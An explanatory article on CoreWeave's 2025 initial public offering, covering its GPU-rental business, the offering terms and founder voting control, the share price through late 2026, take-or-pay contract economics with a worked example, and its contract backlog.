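# CoreWeave's 2025 initial public offering and the finances of AI compute providers

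## What CoreWeave sells and how it grew before the listing

CoreWeave, Inc., based in Livingston, New Jersey, rents computing power to AI developers. In March 2025 it held its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public. Companies that go public in the United States must publish a prospectus, a legal document that describes their business, their finances and the risks to investors. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, dated 27 March 2025, is the main source for the company's early finances. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026), nearly twice the revenue for all of 2024.

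### GPU clusters and why developers rent them

CoreWeave sells time on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on a screen, which takes many small calculations that can run at the same time. Training an AI model (repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers as it processes large amounts of data) and inference (running the trained model to answer a user's request) require the same kind of calculation. An ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU) has far fewer calculating units and suits general work such as hosting a website or a database.

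Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, wired together to work on a single task as a cluster. CoreWeave estimates that a cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fibre-optic cable and around 80,000 connections. The chips give off so much heat that newer data centres cool them with liquid. Parts fail often, and during training the failure of one component slows the whole cluster or, more commonly, stops the job. CoreWeave cites evidence that clusters typically reach 35% to 45% of their chips' theoretical performance, so much of the capacity is wasted even when everything works.

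An AI developer can build all this for itself, and some of the largest do, but it then has to pay for the chips upfront, find a building with enough electricity and hire people who can keep the machine running. Renting spreads the cost over time and leaves the construction to someone else. It can also be quicker. CoreWeave advertises that it can deliver capacity as little as two weeks after the servers arrive, though elsewhere in the same document it gives three months as the typical installation time.

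CoreWeave lists its prices in dollars per GPU per hour and charges separately for storage by the gigabyte. Some customers rent for short periods, but 96% of revenue in 2024 came from customers who had reserved capacity in advance, typically for two to five years. CoreWeave therefore mostly sells the use of large blocks of machines for much of their working lives.

### Neoclouds, hyperscalers and landlords

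Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet. The very large ones, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers and sell every kind of computing. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave markets itself as "the AI Hyperscaler", which it claims as a trademark, but its business makes it a neocloud, like Crusoe and Lambda, two smaller companies it names as competitors.

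Part of the difference is technical. The hyperscalers designed their clouds in the 2000s for websites, shops and databases, and they usually put a layer of software between the customer and the machine so that several customers can share it. CoreWeave omits that layer and gives customers direct use of the hardware. Michael Intrator, its chief executive and co-founder, compared the result to a Maserati and the general clouds to minivans (Fortune, 2025). The evidence for CoreWeave's advantage is thinner than his comparison suggests. The company claims up to about 20% better use of its chips than a comparative benchmark, based on internal tests. It also cites a standard speed test in June 2023, in which its cluster trained a model in eleven minutes, 29 times faster than the next competitor, but results on such tests depend on how many chips a company enters as well as how well it runs them.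 Hyperscalers also rent out GPUs, and several both compete with CoreWeave and buy from it. Microsoft was its largest customer in 2024.

*CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) separates hyperscalers from neoclouds by how they fund data centres. Hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can use cash from their existing businesses, while neoclouds have to buy the same chips with money raised from outside. A hyperscaler that misjudges demand for AI can cover the losses with other profits, but CoreWeave has no other business of any size.

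A data-centre landlord is one step further from the AI developer. It provides a building, an electricity supply and usually cooling, and the tenant brings the computers. CoreWeave is such a tenant. At the end of 2024 it leased most of its data-centre space, and one landlord, Core Scientific, had agreed to supply more than 500 megawatts of capacity. On top of rent, CoreWeave pays all or its share of the property taxes, insurance, maintenance, water and power. If a better chip appears and the rental value of the old ones drops, the neocloud bears the loss because it owns the old chips, while the landlord still collects the same rent, provided that the tenant can pay it.

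### From Ethereum mining to AI

In 2016 Intrator and Brian Venturo were working at a New York investment firm that bet on the price of natural gas. They bought a GPU, set it on a pool table in their Manhattan office and used it to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, as Intrator later recalled in a blog post quoted in Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*. Miners earned new coins by running calculations that kept the currency's records secure, and GPUs were well suited to those calculations. In September 2017 they turned the business into a company, The Atlantic Crypto Corporation LLC, with Brannin McBee as the third co-founder.

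The operation moved to a garage in suburban New Jersey and, according to Runtime, was at one point the largest Ethereum miner in the United States. Other companies that needed GPUs but could not afford the big clouds' prices then began asking for access to its chips. Cryptocurrency prices had crashed in 2018, so a second use for the hardware was welcome. The company changed its name to CoreWeave in December 2019 and opened its cloud service in 2020.

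CoreWeave's founders did not set out to serve AI laboratories. Intrator told Fortune (2024) that he and his co-founders had seen that GPUs would have several uses besides Ethereum, but had no idea how large the AI market would become. "I would argue that no one understood it," he said. At the end of 2022 the company was still small. Long-term contracts brought in only 20% of its revenue that year, but 88% in 2023.

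About 88% of CoreWeave's revenue growth in 2023 came from new customers. In 2024 revenue grew by a much larger amount, and more than 95% of the increase came from existing customers. The table shows the company's size over the three years, using figures CoreWeave published for the offering.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16 million | $229 million | $1.9 billion |
| Net loss | $31 million | $594 million | $863 million |
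| Data centres at year-end | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| GPUs at year-end | over 17,000 | over 53,000 | over 250,000 |
| Active power at year-end | about 10 MW | over 70 MW | over 360 MW |
| Contracted power at year-end | – | – | about 1.3 GW |

CoreWeave's revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was $747 million, about four times that of the first quarter, so by the time it went public in March 2025 the company was already much larger than its 2024 revenue implies. Of its $863 million net loss for 2024, $756 million came from accounting adjustments to the value of warrants and similar instruments tied to CoreWeave's own shares, which had risen in value.

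### Why capacity is counted in megawatts

The last two rows of the table measure electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Active power is the electricity a company's data centres already receive. Contracted power is the total it has secured by agreement, including for sites that are not yet running. A little over a quarter of CoreWeave's 1.3 gigawatts of contracted power was active at the end of 2024, and the company expected to bring the full amount into use "over the coming years".

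Cloud companies measure capacity in power because electricity limits how many chips a building can run. A company with money can get more GPUs within months if the manufacturer has them to sell, but a new grid connection can take far longer. CoreWeave told investors that it expected access to power to remain a major bottleneck for AI. Power is also a more consistent measure than the number of GPUs, because speed and power use differ greatly from one generation of GPU to the next.

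CoreWeave's own figures illustrate the second point. The company had roughly 0.6 kilowatts of active power per GPU at the end of 2022 and 1.4 kilowatts at the end of 2024. That power also has to run the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Newer chips that draw more power probably explain much of the rise, although active power can also include capacity for machines that have not arrived. At the 2024 ratio, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 900,000 GPUs, or fewer if the next generation draws more power.

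Contracted power gives CoreWeave room to grow, but it is also a commitment. Many of the company's leases run for several years at a fixed capacity, and it warned that it would be paying for unused space if customers needed less than it expected.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

CoreWeave spent about 26% of its 2024 revenue on running its data centres. Rent was the largest part of this spending. It rose by about $290 million during the year, and that increase alone equalled about 15% of revenue. Spending on power and other utilities rose by about $76 million, so it took at least 4% of revenue.

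Another 50 cents went to technology and infrastructure. Of that, 44 cents was depreciation, the part of the price of long-lived equipment that accountants charge to a given year. CoreWeave had already paid this money when it bought the machines. Much of it ended up with Nvidia, the American chip designer, because CoreWeave used only Nvidia GPUs, as its customers' contracts required. Some of it reached Nvidia through companies such as Dell and Super Micro, which build the chips into servers. Three suppliers accounted for 76% of CoreWeave's purchases in 2024.

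Sales and administration cost 7 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2024, leaving an operating profit of 17 cents. Interest on CoreWeave's borrowing came to 19 cents, so the business covered its operating costs, including depreciation on its equipment, but not quite its interest.

The gap between CoreWeave's spending and its revenue was wider in cash than in its accounts, because a company pays for equipment long before it has finished recording the cost as an expense. In 2024 CoreWeave spent a net $8.7 billion in cash on investment, or about $4.50 for every dollar of revenue. Most of this was capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres. Its operations brought in $2.7 billion, more than the year's revenue, mainly because customers paid for part of their contracts in advance. Investors and lenders supplied a net $7.5 billion.

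A company can raise such money as debt or equity. Debt must be repaid on agreed dates, with interest, whatever the company's profits. Equity is money the company receives in exchange for a share of its ownership. Shareholders have no right to repayment, but they gain if the company prospers. If it fails, lenders are paid first from whatever is left. CoreWeave relied overwhelmingly on debt. By the end of 2024 lenders had committed $12.9 billion, much of it in loans secured on chips and customer contracts, though CoreWeave had not yet drawn all of it. By the time of the offering, the company said it had raised a little over $14.5 billion in debt and equity combined.

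Under this arrangement, CoreWeave has to buy more equipment for each new contract before the contract yields any revenue, so it borrows heavily in years of fast growth. Its revenue rose more than eightfold in 2024, but that figure doesn't show the equipment purchases and borrowing behind the growth.

### What the filing made public

Until March 2025, outsiders saw little of CoreWeave's finances beyond its revenue, and often not even that. Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish their accounts. The public knew about CoreWeave from its own announcements and from press reports, such as Bloomberg's report that private investors had valued it at $23 billion, which Fortune repeated when the company first filed for its IPO. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Files for IPO* described the company as one of the first specialised AI cloud providers to seek money from the public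 markets. Crusoe and Lambda, two other such providers, were still private.

The hyperscalers had published accounts for years, but these included AI chip rental only as part of much larger totals. Almost all of CoreWeave's business is renting out AI chips, so its filing gave investors and its competitors' lenders a first detailed view of what a large neocloud earns on its chips and what it owes for them.

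The prospectus is imperfect evidence because it was written to sell shares as well as to meet disclosure rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, does not vouch for the accuracy of any prospectus. CoreWeave also disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls: too few qualified accounting staff, poor separation of duties and inadequate controls over the software used for its financial reports. It said these had caused no material misstatement. Independent accountants audited the annual financial statements, so the revenue and losses are better supported than the counts of GPUs and megawatts, which are not part of those statements.

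## The March 2025 share offering

CoreWeave sold its first public shares at $40 each on 27 March 2025, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Buyers paid $1.5 billion for 37.5 million shares, about 8% of the company. CoreWeave issued 36.59 million of these, and existing shareholders sold the other 910,000. The underwriters, the banks that arranged the sale, kept $1.12 per share, which left the company with about $1.42 billion before other expenses. The underwriters also had 30 days to buy up to 5.6 million more shares.

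### A smaller offering than planned

CoreWeave had at one time aimed to raise about $4 billion at a valuation above $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). In March, about a week before the sale, it proposed a smaller offering, and the final terms were lower still. Verdict reported the proposal's split between new and existing shares.

| | First proposed | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold by CoreWeave | 47.2 million | 36.6 million |
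| Shares sold by existing holders | 1.8 million | 0.9 million |
| Price per share | $47 to $55 | $40 |
| Amount raised | $2.3 to $2.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Value of the company, fully diluted | up to $32 billion | about $23 billion |

The valuations in the last row come from Wang's *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave downsizes US IPO*. "Fully diluted" means they include shares that employees and investors had the right to acquire later. Without those shares, the company was worth $18.6 billion at the offering price. That price was also 15% below the $47 a share that investors paid in a private sale of CoreWeave stock in October 2024.

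Intrator, the chief executive, blamed the market. He told Brady (2025), in *The CEO of CoreWeave explains why they went public*, that "broader market headwinds" and a loss of enthusiasm for AI shares had made it sensible to cut the size and price of the offering. Some evidence supports this. American companies and their shareholders carried out 187 share sales in the first three months of 2025, down from 243 a year earlier, according to figures Wang cited. The Nasdaq index fell 2.7% on CoreWeave's first day of trading, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave valued at $23 billion in muted Nasdaq debut*. By then, Microsoft's shares had lost 7% since the start of the year and Oracle's 13%.

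The other explanation is that investors doubted the company. Four people familiar with CoreWeave's investor meetings told Wang that investors worried about its long-term growth, financial risks, capital needs and dependence on Microsoft, whose plans for data centres were changing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of low-cost AI models, had also raised industry-wide doubts about whether AI would need so many chips.

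On balance, the second cut looks more like a judgement on CoreWeave's risks than a result of the weak market. Share prices had already slumped when the company proposed $47 to $55, and NBC New York described the market as volatile in its report on that range. Poor conditions therefore explain why CoreWeave gave up on $35 billion better than they explain why investors refused the lower range a week later, after meetings about the company itself. The market may have worsened in that week, and the people who described investors' doubts were anonymous, but Intrator had an obvious reason to prefer the market explanation.

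The shares opened at $39, reached $41.79 and closed at about $40. The wider index fell 2.7% that day, so the flat close suggests that $40 was low enough to attract buyers. This is weak evidence, though, because underwriters often buy shares in the first days of trading to support the price.

### Who bought

Nvidia, CoreWeave's chip supplier and already a shareholder, placed the largest known order. It ordered about $250 million of shares, one-sixth of the offering, according to people who spoke anonymously to BNN Bloomberg and Reuters. Such an order is called an anchor order because it assures other investors that a large buyer has committed.

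The fund manager Fidelity, another existing shareholder, had the right to buy up to 15% of the offering. It had obtained this right in 2023, when it bought shares from CoreWeave's staff and early investors. CoreWeave disclosed that Fidelity used the right, but not how many shares it bought. The full 15% would have cost $225 million. Magnetar, an investment firm that had lent to CoreWeave since 2021 and was its largest outside shareholder, also had purchase rights but waived them on the day the offering was priced. The underwriters set aside another 5% of the shares for employees and other people the company chose.

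If Fidelity and the employees bought all the shares available to them, about 37% of the offering went to existing shareholders and people with ties to the company. New outside investors may therefore have bought less than $1 billion of shares, even at the reduced price.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and a new customer, received 8.75 million shares in a separate transaction just after the offering. The shares were worth $350 million at $40 each, but OpenAI paid no cash for them. CoreWeave had agreed to issue them as part of a computing contract worth up to $11.9 billion. It deducts their value from the revenue it records under that contract, so they were in effect a discount of about 3%.

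### What the money was for

CoreWeave expected to raise about $1.4 billion from the offering after expenses. It planned to use about $1.0 billion to repay a loan with 9.65% interest, due in December 2025. It would put about $500 million into a locked account as security for a second loan, which financed chips, and use $9 million to cover tax on employees' shares.

These commitments add up to slightly more than the offering raised, so nothing was left for new chips. CoreWeave projected that the transactions would leave it with about $110 million less cash to spend freely. If the shares had sold at the middle of the first price range, the company would have had roughly $0.8 billion left after the same commitments.

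CoreWeave invested $8.7 billion in 2024. At that rate, even the full $1.42 billion in proceeds would have lasted only about two months.

Some of the money went to affiliates of J.P. Morgan and MUFG, two of the underwriters, because they were lenders on the loan that CoreWeave repaid. Each stood to receive at least 5% of the net proceeds. Industry rules treat this as a conflict of interest and require another underwriter to check the prospectus independently. Goldman Sachs took that role.

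The offering raised only two months' worth of spending, but Intrator told Brady that the listing was "a means to an end". He intended to build the business mainly with borrowed money, and he expected a public company with a credit rating to pay lower interest. New equity also helps lower a company's borrowing costs, because shareholders bear losses before lenders do. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave's liabilities and preferred shares together exceeded its assets by $414 million. It expected shareholders' equity of about $1.9 billion after the offering, the share issue to OpenAI and the conversion of the preferred shares into ordinary ones.

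### Three share classes and founder control

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and the three founders held all of them. Class C shares carry no votes, and CoreWeave had issued none. Apart from their voting and conversion rules, the three classes are identical, so a Class A share has the same claim on profits as a Class B share.

After the offering there were 346 million Class A shares, with 346 million votes, and 118 million Class B shares, with 1,181 million votes. If the founders wanted to sell the company and every other shareholder voted against it, the founders would win by more than three to one.

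CoreWeave put the founders' combined share of the votes at about 79.9% (37.5% for Intrator, 23.5% for Brian Venturo and 19.0% for Brannin McBee), though they held about 27% of the shares. The share counts in the same document give a voting total of about 78%. Magnetar held or could acquire 108 million Class A shares, nearly as many as the founders' Class B shares, but had 7% of the votes.

This is also why the offering reduced the founders' control so little. Each new share sold to the public added one vote to a total of about 1.5 billion. The founders could reduce their control by selling their Class B shares, which generally become Class A shares when transferred. All remaining Class B shares convert soon after the seventh anniversary of the offering, in 2032, or soon after Intrator leaves the company if that happens first. Holders of two-thirds of the Class B votes can also choose an earlier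 date.

Class C shares could prolong the founders' control. CoreWeave could use them to pay for acquisitions or reward staff without giving other people more votes. It could also issue them to the founders, who could sell them to raise money without giving up votes. The company said it had no current plans to issue any.

Public shareholders who disliked CoreWeave's borrowing could sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders or replace the board. Lenders had more influence because their loan agreements limited what the company could do.

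### What the founders sold

None of the three founders sold shares in the offering. They had already sold some privately on two occasions, when outside investors and existing shareholders offered to buy shares at a fixed price. The amounts below are before tax and costs, and include sales by relatives and affiliated entities.

| | December 2023, at $15.50 | October 2024, at $47 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
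| Michael Intrator | $110 million | $50 million | $160 million |
| Brian Venturo | $72 million | $105 million | $177 million |
| Brannin McBee | $53 million | $98 million | $151 million |
| All three | $235 million | $253 million | $488 million |

The totals agree with an earlier report in The Information that each founder had sold at least $150 million of stock (cited in Garfinkle, 2025, *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*). Almost none of this money went to CoreWeave, because the buyers paid the shareholders directly.

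The founders' large sales are only weak evidence that they expected the price to fall, because at the offering the three still held about 126 million shares, worth $5.0 billion at $40 each. But if CoreWeave had failed, each founder would have kept a fortune from the sales, while a shareholder who had bought at $40 could have lost the whole investment.

The founders sold much more after the listing. By June 2026 CoreWeave's executives had sold over $2.3 billion of shares, most of them the founders', according to Bloomberg Tax's *CoreWeave Founders Have Sold $2.3 Billion in Stock Since IPO* (2026). Venturo alone had sold more than $1.1 billion. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Insiders Sold $1 Billion Post-IPO as AI Rich Cash Out* (2025) described McBee's sales of $426 million in the third quarter of 2025 as pre-arranged, so their timing is little evidence of what he thought of the share price at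 the time.

### The share price since the offering

CoreWeave and its underwriters negotiated the offering price of $40 a share, and the company warned that this price might bear no relation to the later market price. The $18.6 billion valuation applies the offering price to every share, although only about 8% of them were for sale.

CoreWeave's shares sold for $40 each in the offering. At the time, the company's physical and financial assets, less everything it owed, came to $3.26 per share. Buyers paid the other $36.74 for profits they expected in the future, and such expectations can change quickly. The price does not establish that the business is sound, which depends on whether customers keep paying and whether the chips earn enough to repay the loans.

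CoreWeave's shares had more than quadrupled by mid-June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave IPO Investors Sitting on Big Gains Get Chance to Sell* (2025). The market-news site AllMind AI put the peak at about $183. CoreWeave had gained some business in the eleven weeks since the offering, but its business had not improved as much as its share price.

The price may have risen partly because few shares were available. Before an offering, insiders and early investors usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. CoreWeave's lock-up and similar agreements covered substantially all of its existing shares. They ended on 15 August 2025, two trading days after its second quarterly report as a public company, which allowed holders of more than 80% of the Class A shares to sell. The price fell 33% in those two days. Bloomberg Law reported that analysts attributed part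 of the fall to the coming sales, but investors were also reacting to the quarterly results, and the price alone does not show how much each contributed.

The shares then recovered to more than $140 by October 2025, and in June 2026 they still traded at more than double the offering price. When they jumped again in August 2026, short sellers had borrowed and sold over 20% of the shares available for trading, hoping to buy them back for less, according to Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026). If the price rises, many short sellers buy at once to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further. Axios suggested this could explain part of the jump.

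The gain disappeared in November 2026. The shares fell from $53.13 to about $40 within a week, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie nach -24%* (2026), and traded below the offering price on 20 November, according to 每日经济新闻's *CoreWeave跌幅一度达10%，跌破40美元的IPO发行价* (2026). They had recovered to about $48 by 4 December, a price calculated from dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026), which reports a 5.5% fall to $45.31 on the next trading day, when news of a share sale to the trading firm Jane Street unsettled the market.

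An investor who bought at $40 and held until 4 December 2026 gained about 20% in twenty months. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew almost fivefold over roughly the same period.

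## How one customer contract pays for its chips

CoreWeave usually orders equipment only after a customer has signed a contract to use it. Each large contract therefore has its own machines and income, so lenders can judge whether the income will repay the loan for the machines.

### What the customer commits to

Nearly all of these contracts are take-or-pay, which CoreWeave defines as the customer committing to pay for a minimum amount of service whether or not it uses all of it. The customer reserves a number of GPUs for a number of years at a fixed hourly price, and CoreWeave bills it every month for the reserved amount. For example, if a customer reserved 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour, it would owe about $1.5 million a month even if it used none of them. Take-or-pay contracts accounted for 96% of revenue in 2024 and had a weighted-average length of about four years at the end of that year.

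The other 4% came from on-demand rental, in which the customer pays only for the hours it uses and can leave at short notice. Most on-demand revenue has come from customers that already had a contract and temporarily needed extra chips. No one can predict how much a given machine will earn from on-demand rental in three years' time, so that income is poor security for a loan.

Under a take-or-pay contract, CoreWeave sells a service. It keeps the machines running and owes the customer compensation if they fall below an agreed standard, whereas a lease would give the customer control of particular machines. The contract also differs from an option to buy capacity, because the customer can't decide not to buy. OpenAI committed to pay in its first contract, which is for "up to" $11.9 billion through October 2030. The "up to" seems to allow for capacity that CoreWeave delivers late or never delivers.

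The fixed price protects CoreWeave if the market price of computing falls, but it also keeps CoreWeave from benefiting if the market price rises. CoreWeave generally can't charge the customer more when its own costs go up.

CoreWeave warned in its prospectus that customers might stop accepting take-or-pay terms. Customers still accepted these terms at the end of 2025, when the average contract had lengthened to five years, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. CoreWeave still has shorter contracts as well. Global Data Center Hub reported that management partly credited them for better margins in the third quarter of 2026, and that CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan designed for them.

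### Prepayments

The customer typically prepays part of the price on signing. Across CoreWeave's active contracts, these prepayments averaged between 15% and 25% of total contract value at the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024. CoreWeave orders the equipment at about the time of signing, pays its suppliers on delivery and then installs the equipment. Once the cluster is running, CoreWeave bills the customer at the end of each month.

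CoreWeave usually credits the prepayment against the bills for the contract's final months. During those months it has to supply the service and pay for rent and electricity without collecting more cash. In some contracts it credits the prepayment at the start instead.

A prepayment is a liability because CoreWeave owes the customer computing time in return, and may owe a refund if it fails to supply that time. CoreWeave records the cash as an asset and an equal amount as a liability called "deferred revenue". As it provides the computing time, it reduces the liability and records revenue.

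Customer prepayments are a liability, but they do not count as debt and carry no stated interest. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) treats their exclusion from debt as important for how investors judge the company's borrowing. But a customer that pays years in advance would normally want something in return, such as a lower hourly price. Global Data Center Hub calls prepayments the cheapest money CoreWeave can raise, unless they come with undisclosed price concessions.

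By late 2026 CoreWeave depended heavily on customers' advance payments. Deferred revenue rose by $2.13 billion in the third quarter, while operations generated $1.98 billion in cash. Without the increase in advance payments, operations would have used about $150 million more cash than they produced, partly because unpaid customer bills grew by $1.74 billion.

Intrator then told investors to expect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Management said more than $3 billion of this related to infrastructure already running. CoreWeave has already bought those machines, so that part is closer to a general loan from customers than a down payment on chips. CoreWeave will count all of the prepaid service as revenue later, but will receive no new cash for it then.

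### How a customer can stop paying

A take-or-pay customer does not have to pay for capacity that CoreWeave fails to supply.

Microsoft signed a master services agreement with CoreWeave in February 2023 and orders reserved capacity under it. Either company can end the agreement on 45 days' written notice of a breach, or if the other becomes insolvent. OpenAI's agreement also lets either side terminate "for cause", which broadly means that the other side has broken its promises. In describing the two agreements, CoreWeave mentions no right to terminate simply because the customer needs fewer chips.

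Smaller failures lead to smaller penalties. Most of CoreWeave's agreements commit it to a level of service, and when it falls short it may have to credit the customer's account or refund money. It had already done so for some customers before the share offering, in one case because it could not get enough electricity for the customer's project. It also warned that customers might terminate their contracts and reclaim what they had prepaid.

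How strictly a customer enforces these rights probably depends on the market. If rental prices have fallen by half, a customer with an old contract can save a lot of money by finding a breach and renting elsewhere. If chips are scarce, the customer has good reason to overlook a delay.

CoreWeave had such a delay in November 2025, when a data-centre developer fell behind schedule. The customer accepted a later delivery date and a later end to the contract, so the contract kept its full value, Fortune (2025) reported. CoreWeave still lowered the midpoint of its 2025 revenue forecast by $150 million. Demand for chips was very strong at the time, so the episode is weak evidence of what customers would do in a glut.

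A customer can also run out of money. CoreWeave would still owe its landlords, suppliers and lenders, and at the time of the offering it had no insurance against customers failing to pay. It relied on credit checks, prepayments and customers with investment-grade credit ratings, which provided most of its contract revenue.

### An illustrative contract

This example uses invented round numbers. CoreWeave buys $100 million of equipment for a customer that has agreed to pay $55 million a year for four years, or $220 million in total. Running the equipment costs 30% of the contract price. The customer prepays 20% of the total, or $44 million, which CoreWeave credits against its bills evenly over four years. CoreWeave borrows the remaining $56 million of the equipment cost at 10% interest and repays the loan in four equal annual payments.

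| | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Contract price | 55.0 |
| Credit for the prepayment | −11.0 |
| Cash from the customer | 44.0 |
| Running costs | −16.5 |
| Cash available for the loan | 27.5 |
| Loan payment | −17.7 |
| Cash left over | 9.8 |

The contract brings in $27.5 million a year, of which about $17.7 million goes to loan payments. CoreWeave keeps the rest, about $39 million over four years, and owns the used equipment at the end. It has put in none of its own money, because the customer and the lender together paid the full $100 million.

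The example leaves out sales and administration costs. At the 2024 rate of 7 cents per dollar of revenue, they would take another $3.9 million a year and leave about $6 million.

Crediting the prepayment evenly also makes the cash flow look steadier than it usually is. If CoreWeave credited the whole $44 million at the end, as it normally does, it would have $20.8 million left over in each of the first three years and a shortfall of $23.2 million in the fourth. The four-year total would be the same, but CoreWeave would have to cover the shortfall with cash saved from the earlier years or find the money elsewhere.

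At 16% interest, the annual loan payment rises to $20.0 million and the cash left over falls to $7.5 million. Over the four years, about $9 million goes to the lender as extra interest instead of to CoreWeave's shareholders. The customer is unaffected because its price is fixed. The rate would have to reach about 34% before loan payments used up all the available cash.

CoreWeave's interest rates could rise. According to the company, all the debt under its credit facilities had variable rates at the end of 2025, and it had not hedged most of it. However, its average cost of debt in the third quarter of 2026 was 7.9%, below the 10% in the example.

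Suppose **delivery is six months late**, loan payments begin on the original schedule, and CoreWeave pays no running costs until the cluster starts. In the first year, CoreWeave has only $13.75 million toward a $17.7 million loan payment, so it must find $3.9 million elsewhere. If the customer agrees to extend the contract by six months (the customer in November 2025 also agreed to a later end date), CoreWeave receives the missing income after it has repaid the loan and still keeps about $39 million in total.

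If the end date does not move, CoreWeave loses six months of billing. It keeps about $20 million instead of $39 million, and the lender still receives every payment if CoreWeave covers the first-year gap. CoreWeave fares worst if the customer terminates the contract and reclaims its prepayment. It would then owe $44 million to the customer and $56 million to the lender, a total equal to the full price of the equipment, and would have no income from the machines until it found another renter.

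If the customer stops paying at the start of year three, CoreWeave has kept $19.7 million in cash from the first two years and still owes the lender $30.7 million. Even if it has saved all of that cash, it is $11 million short of what it needs to repay the loan. It has a legal claim on the customer for the remaining $88 million, but that claim may be worth very little if the customer is insolvent.

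Who bears the loss then depends on what CoreWeave can earn from the chips. To cover the running costs and the loan payments, a new customer would have to start at once and pay at least 62% of the old price. If the chips earn less, CoreWeave makes up the difference from its other income, provided the loan terms require it and it has the money. Otherwise, the lender takes the loss. The original customer may also lose money, because it has prepaid for $22 million of service it has not received.

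CoreWeave is better protected if it credits the prepayment at the end. The customer would have paid its first two years of bills in full, so CoreWeave would have kept $41.7 million. It could repay the whole loan and have $11 million left, unless it had already spent the money on other contracts. The customer would also have a stronger reason to keep paying, because it could lose the whole $44 million.

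A customer's failure is the most dangerous of the changes tested here because it is likely to coincide with low rental prices. AI companies are most likely to run out of money when demand for AI is weak, which is also when CoreWeave would find it hardest to rent the chips to another customer at 62% of the old price.

### The claimed payback of 2.5 years

CoreWeave told investors that it expected to recover its spending on equipment in about 2.5 years on average, based on the contracts in effect at the end of 2024. It calculates this figure per GPU:

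*payback in years = (cost of equipment − customer prepayment) ÷ (adjusted EBITDA margin × yearly contract revenue)*

The cost per GPU is what CoreWeave spent on equipment that entered service during a quarter, divided by the number of GPUs that entered service. Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and some other items, such as share-based pay. The margin is adjusted EBITDA as a share of revenue.

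At a 70% margin, the formula gives the illustrative contract a payback period of $56 million divided by $38.5 million, or about 1.5 years. Without the prepayment, the period would be 2.6 years. The formula subtracts the prepayment from the cost but still counts the full contract revenue, including the part the prepayment covers. This is reasonable if CoreWeave credits the prepayment at the end of the contract, because the customer then pays the early bills in full. If CoreWeave credits the prepayment evenly over the contract, it recovers its outlay in 2.0 years.

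The illustrative contract is therefore much more profitable than CoreWeave's average one. With the same four-year term, 20% prepayment and 30% running costs, a payback of 2.5 years implies that $100 million of equipment earns only about $39 million a year. The prepayment is $31 million, and the loan is $69 million. At 10% interest, the loan payments are $21.7 million a year, but the contract leaves only $19.6 million a year to cover them.

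On these assumptions, a contract with CoreWeave's claimed payback period falls about $2 million a year short of repaying its loan, mainly because of interest, which the formula omits. Borrowing at 7.9% would halve the shortfall, and a five-year contract with a five-year loan and the same payback period would eliminate it. The longer contracts that CoreWeave signed in 2025 therefore matter more than one might expect from an extra year.

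The payback figure also omits tax, share-based pay and the months between paying for equipment and switching it on. It includes most ordinary overheads, because CoreWeave uses the whole company's profit margin. The figure is a forecast that assumes the customers pay and the machines work.

The calculation also leaves out what the chips will earn after the first contract ends, because it stops once CoreWeave has recovered its outlay. CoreWeave expects to rent them out again, as it had already done with some of its A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In the 2.5-year example, renting the chips for a fifth year at a little over half the original price would make up the whole shortfall. Prices were well above that level in the third quarter of 2026, when management said that older chips rented for 30% to 50% more than in the previous quarter, but computing capacity was scarce at the time.

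## Contract backlog and how much of it becomes revenue

CoreWeave regularly publishes its backlog, the total value of the service it has sold but not yet delivered. At the end of September 2026, the backlog was $132.5 billion, about ten times the revenue the company expected for that year.

### Two measures of undelivered service

American accounting rules require companies to disclose their remaining performance obligations (RPO), the contracted revenue for services they have yet to deliver. CoreWeave's prospectus says the company starts with the price customers have agreed to pay for undelivered service. It then subtracts estimates of the credits it may owe when its service falls below the agreed standard and of the revenue it may never record because it delivers late. It bases these estimates on past experience and the facts of each contract.

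Revenue backlog is CoreWeave's own measure and is wider than RPO. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave defines it as RPO plus "other amounts we estimate will be recognized as revenue" under committed contracts, provided that CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available. The definition does not itemise these other amounts, but they probably include revenue that RPO leaves out because delivery might be late.

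CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the market regulator, lists remaining performance obligations (RPO) of $60.7 billion at the end of 2025. CoreWeave put its backlog on the same date at $66.8 billion. The $6.1 billion difference was about 9% of the backlog, down from about 10% three months earlier.

The difference is small, but the evidence for RPO is stronger. Year-end RPO appears in the notes to the audited accounts, while the additional amounts in the backlog are management's estimates. CoreWeave lists those amounts among its forward-looking statements, which it warns may prove wrong.

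CoreWeave's stated deductions account for its own failures to deliver, but not for customers' failures to pay. Neither backlog measure discounts payments that are years away. A dollar that a young AI company owes in 2030 therefore counts as much as a dollar that Microsoft owes next month.

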